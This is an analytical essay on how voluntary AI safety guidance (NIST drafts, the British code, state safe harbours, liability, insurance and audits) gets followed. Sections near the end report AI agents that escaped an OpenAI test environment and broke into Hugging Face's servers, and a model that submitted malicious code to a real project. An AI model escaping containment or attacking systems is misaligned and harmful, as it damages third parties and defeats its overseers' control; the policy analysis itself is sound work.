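AI 800-1 follows a much broader document, the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in 2023. An unsigned online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, summarises the framework's four functions, which are to govern, map, measure and manage. A developer worried that someone might steal its weights would govern the risk by making a named executive responsible for it. It would map the risk by finding out where every copy is and who might want one, and measure it by hiring people to try to steal the weights. It would manage the risk by fixing the most serious weaknesses first.

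These functions could apply equally well to a bank's credit-scoring software, so many organisations can use the framework, but it gives little guidance on any one risk. In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It covers more specific dangers, including prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model processes), data poisoning (tampering with training data) and model extraction (copying a model by querying it).

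The framework has changed slowly. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but NIST had not published a new draft by April 2026. It released a draft of version 2.0 on 9 December 2026, almost four years after version 1.0. The draft keeps the four functions. Because some state laws refer to the framework, even modest changes in wording could have legal effects.

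NIST has moved faster on AI agents. In February 2026 it began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims for agents that people can adopt with confidence, that act securely for their users and that work with other software. These aims can conflict. An agent that connects easily to a user's email, bank and calendar is more useful, but someone who takes control of it can do more damage.

Cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026, and a further document in October dealt with agents that developers are still training or testing. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, set out by NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, working with the National Security Agency. The practices are aimed especially at unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards that work on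 long tasks with little supervision. The British institute's test in July, when a model submitted malicious code to a real software project, closely matched those conditions, so government testers need this advice as much as companies do.

### The British code and the ETSI standard

Britain's guidance on AI security progressed further than NIST's AI 800-1. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, with 13 principles that cover an AI system from its design to its disposal. The code uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to follow it and "should" for what it recommends. From the start, the government planned to take the code to ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies, governments and universities. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code within months, and later developed it into a European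 Standard, EN 304 223.

The code had an easier subject than AI 800-1 because it concerns the security of AI systems, where engineers can build on decades of experience with other software. Developers following AI 800-1 also have to predict what criminals will do with abilities that nobody has measured yet. Still, the British route has the advantage that once a standards body has adopted the text, companies in other countries can use it and no single government can withdraw it, whereas a new minister can drop a government's own code.

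Standards bodies also have their own problems. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes a trade-off between responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. Including more countries and organisations makes a standard more widely acceptable but slows the work and may leave fewer participants who understand frontier models. Companies lead most standards bodies, which brings in technical knowledge but also gives the companies a chance to shape the requirements they will face. The two main international bodies, ISO and IEC, typically revise a standard every five years and charge for most of their documents. ETSI's standards are free to download, which matters to small developers deciding whether to use them.

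### Choosing how precise to be, and how early to publish

Guidance can recommend a process, such as hiring a red team, or an outcome, such as a model that the red team fails to misuse. Between its first and second drafts, AI 800-1 moved from recommending an outcome towards recommending a process. The first draft recommended that developers verify that a well-resourced red team could not misuse the model before calling misuse unlikely. The second recommends evaluating whether a red team can misuse it. A developer whose red team succeeded would still have followed that recommendation, although other parts of the second draft call for a response.

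Outcomes are closer to what the public cares about, but judging them depends on good measurement. A red team that fails after two weeks doesn't prove that a criminal will fail after a year. Where measurement is weak, the guidance should call for both outcomes and practices, and state how much time, money and access the red team had. Otherwise a developer can appear to achieve the outcome by hiring a bad red team.

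A second choice is how specific to make the guidance. The SIIA, a software industry association, objected that the first draft of AI 800-1 treated powerful models as if they were all alike. NIST has since tried leaving more to the user. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft that gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations. This suits organisations that use AI for different things, such as a hospital and a car maker, but is much less suitable for comparing two frontier models, because each developer could design an evaluation that its own model passes.

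Users also want specific advice that doesn't keep changing. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants in a NIST workshop raised both the need for specific guidance and the stability of the document over time. An agency can partly meet both demands by keeping principles in a main document and technical details in an annex that it revises more often. The second draft of AI 800-1 was arranged somewhat like this, with separate appendices for biology and cybersecurity, but NIST would have had to keep updating them.

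Publishing early also helps only if the agency reviews the document later. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of "preliminary best practices" for testing language models and stated that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. Publishing at that stage was reasonable because developers were already testing models, and tentative advice was better than none. But a draft with no review date can remain tentative for years while its users forget that it is provisional.

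AI 800-1 is already partly out of date, even though it hasn't been finished. Its second draft covers deliberate misuse by people and explicitly excludes accidental harm. By 2026 agents were taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for, as in the British institute's July test, and AI 800-1 offers developers little advice about that. An agency can tell whether its guidance has become outdated in this way by checking how many of the past year's serious incidents it covers. For frontier AI, it should probably do this at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident of a new kind.

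### Grading the evidence

The SIIA also asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where it couldn't offer technical guidance on how to carry them out. This would have suited companies that wanted to do less, but it was still a good idea. The possible safeguards in the second draft include filtering dangerous material out of training data, training a model to refuse harmful requests, and making it forget what it has learned. The institute noted that the effectiveness of safeguards varies widely, but it did not rank these methods. Elsewhere it warned that models trained to refuse will often comply if someone rewords the request, but a reader in a hurry could easily miss that this applies to one of the listed safeguards.

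Many writers of clinical guidelines use a well-tested system called GRADE, which rates the quality of the evidence from high to very low and separately rates how strongly to recommend a treatment. The separation matters for AI because an easy precaution against a catastrophe can deserve a strong recommendation even when the evidence is weak. For example, there may be no controlled study of requiring two people at an AI company to approve the export of a model's weights, but this precaution takes little effort and has obvious value against a single dishonest employee. A developer that sees only "low-quality evidence" will be tempted to skip it. If the guidance also includes "strongly recommended, based on experience in other fields," the developer at least knows how strong the recommendation is and what supports it.

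Grades would also help a government decide what to fund. If an important recommendation rests only on expert opinion, it is an obvious subject for the next grant.

### Making a recommendation checkable

In the main text of AI 800-1's second draft, 26 of the 94 recommendations begin with the word "Consider", and none sets a deadline in days or months. To prevent employees from stealing model weights, the draft recommends that developers "apply appropriate protections against insider threats", such as limiting access or requiring two people to act together. The suggested evidence is a summary of the security measures in place, so a company could claim to have followed the recommendation by locking its server room and describing the lock.

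A checkable version might read as follows, with an invented date and an invented limit:

> By 30 June 2027, a developer should ensure that nobody can copy a high-risk model's weights out of secure storage without approval from two authorised employees. It should authorise no more than 50 employees. As evidence, it should keep a list of those employees, a log of every approval, and a signed report from an outside tester who tried to copy the weights using one employee's account.

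The guidance would also have to define "high-risk model", perhaps as one that could seriously help someone carry out a biological attack or a major cyberattack, according to the developer's own tests. An auditor could then check compliance in a few days. The outside test is the most important evidence, because a company can have a sound written policy and still forget to switch off an old account that bypasses it.

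Precise guidance has drawbacks. A developer with 30 employees would meet the limit of 50 by doing nothing, so most of the protection would have to come from the two-person rule. Another developer might have a better system that doesn't fit the wording. AI 800-1 sensibly lets developers use an alternative if they document why it works at least as well. Passing the test also wouldn't show that the weights were safe from a foreign intelligence service, which no developer could promise when RAND looked into it in 2024.

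Guidance is too vague if two auditors, given the same document and the same company's records, disagree about whether the company followed it. If every developer complies on the day of publication without changing anything, either practice was already good or the document requires too little. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* covers a NIST report that found AI standards often lack clear metrics. The report proposes a "theory of change", an account of how a standard should produce its benefits. For the two-person rule recommended above, the theory would be that developers adopt the rule, fewer employees can copy the weights alone, and thefts become rarer. An agency can measure the first two steps directly, but it may never learn about a successful theft.

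### Industry influence and antitrust law

The companies that follow guidance on frontier AI also know most about the subject, so an agency can't write it well without them, but they may recommend whatever they already do. A series of revisions that all make the advice easier to follow would be one sign of this. AI 800-1 only partly fits that pattern, because the institute dropped the risk thresholds but added two-person control and detailed advice on biology and cyberattacks. An agency could make companies' influence easier to see by publishing a table of the important comments, who made them and how it responded. Counting comments isn't enough, because a large company has the money to prepare a better-argued one than a university researcher writing in their spare time.

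Companies sometimes share too little. Antitrust law bars competitors from fixing prices, dividing up markets or agreeing to restrict what they sell. If two developers agreed to delay their models until both had passed a safety test, the agreement might protect the public, but it would also be an agreement between rivals to keep products off the market. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the possibility of legal action may deter companies from cooperating, even if the fear has little basis. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. General US guidelines on collaboration between competitors had existed since 2000, but in 2024 they stopped being the enforcement agencies' joint position.

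The antitrust risk depends heavily on what companies share. Sharing a release schedule is riskier than sharing a method for detecting deception in a model, because the schedule has much more to do with prices and output. A joint pause is harder still to defend. Companies already cooperate in some of the safer ways. As Felstead notes, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. So antitrust law hasn't prevented all cooperation, and a company may use it as an excuse not to reveal an embarrassing failure.

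Guidance writers will notice the effect when every company gives them the same general answers in public and nobody describes a failure. They can partly avoid it by interviewing companies separately and publishing what they learn without names or commercial details. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop, distinguishes continuing exchanges among developers, researchers and governments from formal incident reports to an authority. A confidential report raises fewer antitrust worries because competitors don't see it, but that also means they learn nothing from it unless the authority passes the lesson on. Felstead also proposes safe harbours for responsible cooperation, which would need careful limits so that companies couldn't use "safety" as an excuse to keep out a smaller rival.

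### The White House's unpublished framework

A simpler defect of the voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 is that the public can't read it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The administration did invite AI companies to review the document. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. CBS News noted in September that it had not been published, and there is no sign that it has been since.

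Officials have a legitimate reason to keep part of such a framework secret. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to do badly on them, and criminals would learn which abilities the government considers most dangerous. But the White House could say which models the framework covers, what access testers need, how long a review takes, who decides the result and how a developer can challenge it, without revealing the tasks. Without that information, a small developer can't prepare for a review, independent researchers can't point out a mistake in the method, and companies that saw the framework early have an advantage.

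## Getting guidance followed without a mandate

Marchant and Gutierrez's database covers 634 soft-law programmes dating from 2001 to 2019. Only about 30% of them publicly mention any mechanism for implementation or enforcement, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, their announcement of the database. The share with a mechanism that works is probably lower, because a programme only had to mention one to count.

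Marchant and Gutierrez sorted the mechanisms by whether they depend on an organisation's own resources or on outsiders. They also separated actions, which they call levers, from the people or groups responsible for carrying them out, which they call roles.

| | Inside the organisation | Outside the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Levers | Staff training, procedures, public commitments, indicators, a budget | Checks by a third party, influence over suppliers and partners |
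| Roles | A champion, a dedicated unit, a committee, backing from top executives | An outside committee |

Most of these are measures a company applies to itself. But *Soft law 2.0*, a longer account of the same data, reports that 82% of the programmes aimed to influence other organisations. An agency can recommend that a developer set up a safety committee, but it can't appoint the members or make the chief executive listen to them. Only 16 of the 634 programmes were certification schemes or similar, compared with 344 sets of recommendations or strategies and 158 sets of principles. The data end three years before ChatGPT was released, so they don't show whether later programmes are better.

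A company that has no reason to follow guidance won't set up the processes to do so. *Soft law 2.0* lists several reasons that have worked for other technologies. Video game publishers introduced their own age ratings to keep the government from intervening. Companies also comply to protect their reputation or to get something that requires compliance, such as insurance or a grant. The prospect of a court making them pay for harm can be a further reason.

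### Negligence law

California makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", in the words of the state Legislature's analysis of a recent bill. That phrase doesn't specify what an engineer should do, so an injured person's lawyer may turn to published guidance. The developer can use the same guidance to show that it was careful. The guidance doesn't guarantee a win for either side, since a jury may decide that it was too lax or didn't suit the case.

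Guidance mainly helps show that the defendant was careless. The injured person must usually also prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the carelessness caused the harm, and that they suffered a kind of loss the law compensates. Courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses, the kind many cyberattacks cause.

A court can find a developer negligent even if its rivals were equally careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could lag behind what was reasonable. Published guidance makes it easier to argue that an industry has lagged, because it shows that somebody had identified the precaution and thought it practical.

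California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule comes from AB 316 (California Legislature, 2025), which took effect in January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts connects it to a case in which Air Canada argued, without success, that its customer service chatbot was a separate legal entity. Defendants can still dispute whether their AI caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it, and they can still argue that someone else was at fault.

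Negligence law is a weak way to enforce vague guidance. Under many of NIST's draft recommendations on misuse, a developer need only "consider" a precaution, and it can easily claim to have done so. Enforcement also depends on a victim who knows what happened and is willing to sue. A company that has lost data to a frontier developer's AI agents may not want a long lawsuit against a developer whose models it uses or hosts.

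### How much liability changes a developer's decision

Suppose a precaution costs a firm $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million harm from 1% to 0.4%. The precaution prevents an average of $3 million in harm a year, so society gains a net $1 million a year if the firm adopts it.

The firm compares the precaution's cost with its own expected saving, which is (p − q) × s × H, where p is the chance of harm without the precaution, q the chance with it, s the share of the harm the firm expects to pay for, and H the size of the harm. A firm may expect to pay only half because some victims won't sue and others won't be able to prove fault. It then saves 0.6% of $250 million, or $1.5 million, so it won't spend $2 million on the precaution.

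Suppose an agency publishes guidance that recommends the precaution. Fault becomes easier to prove, and the firm expects to pay 80% of any harm. Its saving rises to $2.4 million, so it adopts the precaution. The guidance changes the decision only if it raises the expected share above two-thirds, so an increase from 50% to 60% would have no effect.

A safe harbour could persuade the same firm to adopt the precaution without making fault any easier to prove. If a firm that follows the guidance no longer has to pay for harm, adopting the precaution removes its entire expected liability of 1% of $250 million, or $2.5 million. The firm therefore adopts it, even though it would still expect to pay only half of any harm if it didn't. In this example, a full safe harbour works whenever the firm expects to pay at least 40% of any harm if it doesn't adopt the precaution.

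Victims bear part of the cost. Without the precaution, they suffer $5 million of harm in an average year and recover half of it, which leaves $2.5 million uncompensated. With the safe harbour, they suffer $2 million and recover nothing. They are slightly better off as a group, but an injured person who would have won a lawsuit is much worse off. The guidance that raised the firm's share to 80% would have left victims with only $400,000 of uncompensated losses.

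### Safe harbours in Ohio, Texas and Colorado

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses a defence when someone claims that their poor security led to a breach of personal data. The business has to prove that it created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The Act lists several, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the ISO 27000 standards. It allows a small business a simpler programme than a large one, and it gives businesses a year to update their programmes after a framework changes. The defence covers tort claims, such as negligence, but not claims that the business broke a contract.

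Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, includes NIST guidance in one of its legal defences. The Act bans building or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or discriminating unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, feedback, or following state guidelines. It also has a defence if it finds the violation in an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

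Colorado's 2024 AI Act combined a similar defence with a broader duty. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in employment, lending and similar decisions. A company had a defence if it found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard or an equivalent. The defence never took effect because the legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026 and then, in May, replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, which starts in January 2027.

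| | Ohio | Texas | Colorado's 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the claim | People harmed by a data breach | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Role of the framework | A security programme that reasonably conforms to one | Substantial compliance, if an internal review found the violation | Compliance, after the company finds and cures the violation |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Replaced before it took effect |

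Only Ohio's defence works like the safe harbour in the example, since it protects a company against claims by people it may have harmed. But it covers personal data, not dangerous AI models. The Texas defence would give a frontier developer little reason to spend $2 million on containing its agents. The Texas Act punishes intent rather than carelessness, and its fine for a violation that a company can't cure is $80,000 to $200,000. The defence also doesn't cover a victim's negligence claim.

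These laws also give NIST's revisions legal effects that NIST may not have considered. Texas refers to the latest version of the generative AI profile, so if NIST removed a recommendation, a company there could probably stop following it immediately and keep its defence. Ohio gives companies up to a year to adopt a revision, which is easier for them but lets them rely on advice that NIST has already replaced.

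### Whether a safe harbour rewards paperwork

Critics object that a company can earn this protection with paperwork alone. Suppose the firm in the example could satisfy an auditor by spending $200,000 on policies that leave the risk at 1%. A safe harbour would save it $2.5 million in expected liability, so it would adopt the policies and skip the $2 million precaution. Victims would face the same danger and lose their right to compensation. This is a serious risk if the safe harbour relies on a document like the AI Risk Management Framework, whose four functions are so general that almost any organised company can claim to perform them.

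A safe harbour may also discourage precautions that the guidance doesn't mention. Suppose the firm later learns of a second measure that costs $500,000 and cuts the remaining risk from 0.4% to 0.1%, preventing $1.5 million of harm on average. A firm that expected to pay for half the harm would adopt the measure because it would save $750,000 on average, but a firm with full protection would save nothing by adopting it. Guidance on frontier AI is often out of date, so this effect could matter more than the paperwork.

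Supporters reply that a legislature can demand more than documents. Ohio requires a business to comply with its written programme and to prove that it did. A stricter law could protect only companies that had followed recommendations that can be checked, such as having an outsider try to steal the weights and fixing any weaknesses this revealed. It could also withhold protection from a company that knew of a danger the guidance did not cover.

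A legislature can also offer weaker protection. Connecticut's 2021 cybersecurity law shields companies with a suitable security programme from punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, but victims can still recover their actual losses. A legislature could also have courts presume that a company was careful if it followed the guidance, while letting a victim rebut this with evidence. If the presumption reduced the firm's expected share from 50% to 10%, following the guidance would save it $2.3 million, enough to justify the $2 million precaution. The second measure would save it only $150,000, so it would still refuse to spend $500,000 on it.

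These replies answer the paperwork objection if someone has written guidance precise enough to check compliance against. They don't help when a safe harbour is tied to general principles, which are most of what US agencies have published for frontier AI. Legislatures would do better to wait for precise guidance before protecting companies that follow it.

### When the harm exceeds what the firm can pay

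These calculations assume that the firm can pay. Suppose it is worth only $150 million. Even if it expects a court to hold it liable for 80% of a $500 million harm, it can lose no more than $150 million. The precaution saves it 0.6% of that, or $900,000, and a safe harbour raises the saving to 1%, or $1.5 million. Both are less than the precaution's $2 million cost, so the firm won't take it in either case.

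| Situation | Firm's yearly saving | Adopts a $2 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays half of any harm | $1.5 million | No |
| Pays 80% because guidance makes fault easier to prove | $2.4 million | Yes |
| Pays half, with a safe harbour for followers | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Owes 80%, but is worth only $150 million | $0.9 million | No |
| Safe harbour, but is worth only $150 million | $1.5 million | No |

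Better guidance can't solve this, because the firm already expects to lose everything. Raising its share from 80% to 100% would make no difference.

The gap is far larger for a catastrophe, which no developer could pay for. Liability therefore gives a developer little reason to take expensive precautions against one, though it may take them anyway to protect its reputation or out of conscience. This makes negligence law and safe harbours weakest against catastrophic risks, which worry governments most.

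### Insurance

An insurer can charge less to a company that takes precautions. If it covers the half of a $500 million harm that the original firm expects to pay, its expected payout is $2.5 million a year without the precaution and $1 million with it. Competition would push it to offer a discount of about $1.5 million. The precaution would have saved the firm the same amount without insurance, so the $2 million cost still isn't worthwhile. Insurance does make the saving more visible to a finance director, who sees the discount every year but may never see the disaster.

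An insurer can offer the discount only if it can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Published guidance can help by giving the insurer questions to ask. But insurers set prices mainly from past claims, and there are few for frontier AI. An insurer that can't judge the precautions will charge everyone the same, and a company with full cover then saves nothing by being careful. A single flaw in a widely used model could also harm thousands of customers at once, whereas an insurer normally relies on most of its customers making no claim in a given year. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies.

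Voluntary insurance doesn't fix the problem of a firm that can't pay, either. Without cover, the $150 million firm loses an average of $1.5 million a year, so it would be foolish to pay $2.5 million for a policy that mostly protects other people. A large customer could require the cover, and then the firm would have to weigh the premium against the value of the contract.

### Government purchasing and research grants

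As a customer, the government can reward a precaution directly. When the original firm expected to pay for half of any harm, the precaution cost it $500,000 more than it saved. A government contract that required the precaution and yielded more than $500,000 a year in profit would make the precaution worth adopting. Unlike liability, this also works on a firm that could never pay for the disaster, because the contract is profitable whether or not the firm would survive a lawsuit.

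The US government already uses its purchasing to get companies to follow NIST's cybersecurity guidance. Cloud companies that want to sell to federal agencies must show that they meet controls drawn from a NIST catalogue, and many defence contractors must follow another NIST publication when protecting sensitive information. A contractor that lies about complying can face a claim for defrauding the government. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity.

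Government purchasing has less influence on a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere. Such a developer can also sell the government a careful version and everyone else a less careful one, unless the contract covers how it trains and stores all its models. And a government doesn't always want more safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A developer that learns from this will attend to what the buyer wants, which may differ from what the guidance recommends.

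Grant conditions can also get guidance followed, as American biosafety guidelines show. A funder can require grant recipients to follow a named document and stop paying them if they don't. This suits universities and small laboratories, which need the money and often handle powerful open-weight models. It costs the state little, but the funder has to check compliance, and funders that make many small grants rarely have the staff to do so.

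Frontier developers don't need such grants. OpenAI, for example, donates to the UK Alignment Project rather than receiving grants from it. A government would have a better bargaining position if it could offer something developers are short of, such as electricity, land or secret information about attackers, and ask them to follow its guidance in return.

### Certification and audit

Customers, insurers and funders rarely have the skill to inspect a developer themselves. An auditor can inspect the developer once for all of them and issue a certificate. The developer then goes through one inspection instead of many, and a hospital buying an AI system can ask for the certificate without employing its own AI experts.

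An audit requires criteria that two auditors would apply in the same way, access to the company's records and systems, and enough time. For example, the previous section described a rule that two employees must approve any export of a high-risk model's weights. If a company exported weights 1,000 times in a year and one employee acted alone on ten of them, an auditor who checks 50 exports at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. Checking every export would catch them if the log is complete, but an employee who intends to steal the weights will try to keep the theft out of the log.

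A certificate can also cover less than buyers assume. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. A company could hold the certificate, follow its own procedures and still release a model that helps criminals. Certificates also last for years, during which developers release new models every few months.

A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, so a strict auditor may lose customers to a lenient one. A government could weaken this incentive to be lenient without making audits compulsory. For example, it could accept audit certificates from bidders for its contracts only if an independent body had assigned the auditor. Some other buyers would presumably copy the requirement.

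### The law against deceptive claims

A company can break a voluntary commitment without a direct penalty, but it may not be able to legally mislead the public about whether it is complying. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. If a developer tells customers that two employees must approve every export of its model weights, when one employee can export them alone, a regulator can sue over the false statement even though no law requires two approvals.

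Deception law can give guidance legal force when a company claims to follow it. Guidance recommends a practice, customers ask whether the company follows it, and once the company says yes, that answer has to be true from then on. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the practice was necessary, only that the company made the claim, that the claim was likely to mislead people, and, under federal law, that it mattered to their decisions.

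But a carefully worded promise is hard to enforce. "We aim to test our models rigorously" commits a company to very little, and its lawyers will prefer that wording once they have seen a rival sued over a more precise promise. A company can also openly withdraw a promise and stop following the practice the next day. Companies are liable when their conduct doesn't match their promises, so a developer that promises nothing is least exposed to this kind of liability. Some legislatures have responded by requiring developers to publish their safety practices, as California did with SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking commitments that SB 53 had made binding.

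### California's suit against OpenAI

Several of these ways of getting guidance followed are now before the courts because of the break-in at Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. AI agents running on the models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The state alleges that about 1,200 agents took part in a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026). The attack lasted two and a half days and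 involved roughly 17,600 separate actions.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed or ignored signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

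An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the state's suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July, and to stronger safeguards. The first point has some force as a complaint about fairness, but *T.J. Hooper* shows why it may not help much in court. Four nonprofits had in any case sued five developers a few days earlier. In that suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes similar incidents involving several companies' models, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library.

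Bonta sued for public nuisance and under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, as Lecher (2026) explains in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*. The two claims require different proof, and neither is for negligence.

The deception claim is probably the easier one. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone lost money by believing them. It alleges that OpenAI assured people its experiments took place under strict control and constant oversight, and that it never put in place the continuous monitoring described in its own safety document, the Preparedness Framework. If a court agrees, the state will have made a voluntary document legally binding without relying on an AI statute. OpenAI can answer that its wording was more qualified, or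 that its monitoring was in place but failed.

To prove public nuisance, the state has to show that OpenAI's conduct interfered substantially and unreasonably with a right shared by the whole public. That is harder, because the July attack fell mainly on one company. The state answers that unsafe testing threatens every computer connected to the internet, and it cites attacks on other targets that were discovered later, including foreign government databases with health information. The state also has to connect the danger to OpenAI's choices. AB 316 should make it difficult for OpenAI to blame the agents, but the company can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen what they did.

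Published guidance could help establish what was foreseeable and reasonable, but the state might want more of it than existed in July. NIST's second draft on misuse excludes accidental harm. In October, NIST and the cybersecurity agency published incident practices for AI agents that fit this situation closely, but it would be unfair to judge OpenAI's actions in July by them. Cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents in May, which was early enough, although OpenAI could argue that it had only weeks to act on it. OpenAI's own framework and its earlier warnings about AI-powered attacks will probably be better evidence than any government document.

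Guidance may matter more if the state wins. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, and the order would have to be specific enough for the company to obey. A judge who doesn't know how to contain an AI agent could borrow from the October practices, which would then bind OpenAI but remain optional for its rivals. Those rivals would still have a reason to adopt the practices, since they might be sued next.

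The civil penalties are a weaker threat. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it named as defendants. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions in the attack. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it calls unlawful. That could cost much more, but it would require working out how much OpenAI earned by testing models carelessly.

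Hugging Face could most easily prove a loss, but it has not sued. Instead, a legal nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and wants an injunction rather than damages. The group must show an injury of its own, so it points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack, which is a thin connection. The law also covers someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and it's unclear whether an agent's knowledge counts as the company's. AB 316 doesn't obviously settle that question. Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the group's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI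 calls the suit completely without merit.

Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT may test more directly whether guidance can serve as a standard of care. The suit alleges negligence, deception and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). To rule on negligence, the court would have to decide how much care OpenAI should have taken, and either side could cite published guidance. But the Florida Attorney General is concerned with harm to people who use the chatbot, especially children, so the case may do little to define careful testing of unreleased models.

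## What voluntary guidance achieved in other industries

Guidance on frontier AI is too new for anyone to have measured how much it changes what developers do. Chemical companies, doctors and biologists have worked under voluntary guidance for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. The useful studies compare companies or people inside a programme with similar ones outside it, because pollution and accidents often fall for unrelated reasons.

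### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no emission limits. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could have claimed to do so by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress, and the association expelled no member for falling short.

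King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used federally required emissions reports from 3,606 plants, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' fell only about 2 points faster. Industry emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a before-and-after comparison of members alone would probably have made the programme look successful.

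It is safer to conclude that members did no better than non-members than to conclude that they did worse. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record, members' slower progress relative to their peers was no longer statistically significant, though few companies joined or left, which limited what this comparison could detect. They also suggest that the programme may have put pressure on non-members by drawing attention to them. If so, comparing the two groups understates what the programme achieved. But a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), adjusted for companies' choice to join and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

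The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members lowered the estimate to 0.66, which would still save $180 million a year. Companies have their own reasons to prevent explosions, which can destroy their plants and kill their workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people.

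An accident at one company can also hurt its competitors. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this spillover grew after a major crisis in the chemical industry and shrank after the industry set up its Responsible Care programme. The spillover gave chemical companies a reason to care about one another's safety. Its decline may also mean that the programme protected members' reputations whether or not their plants had become safer.

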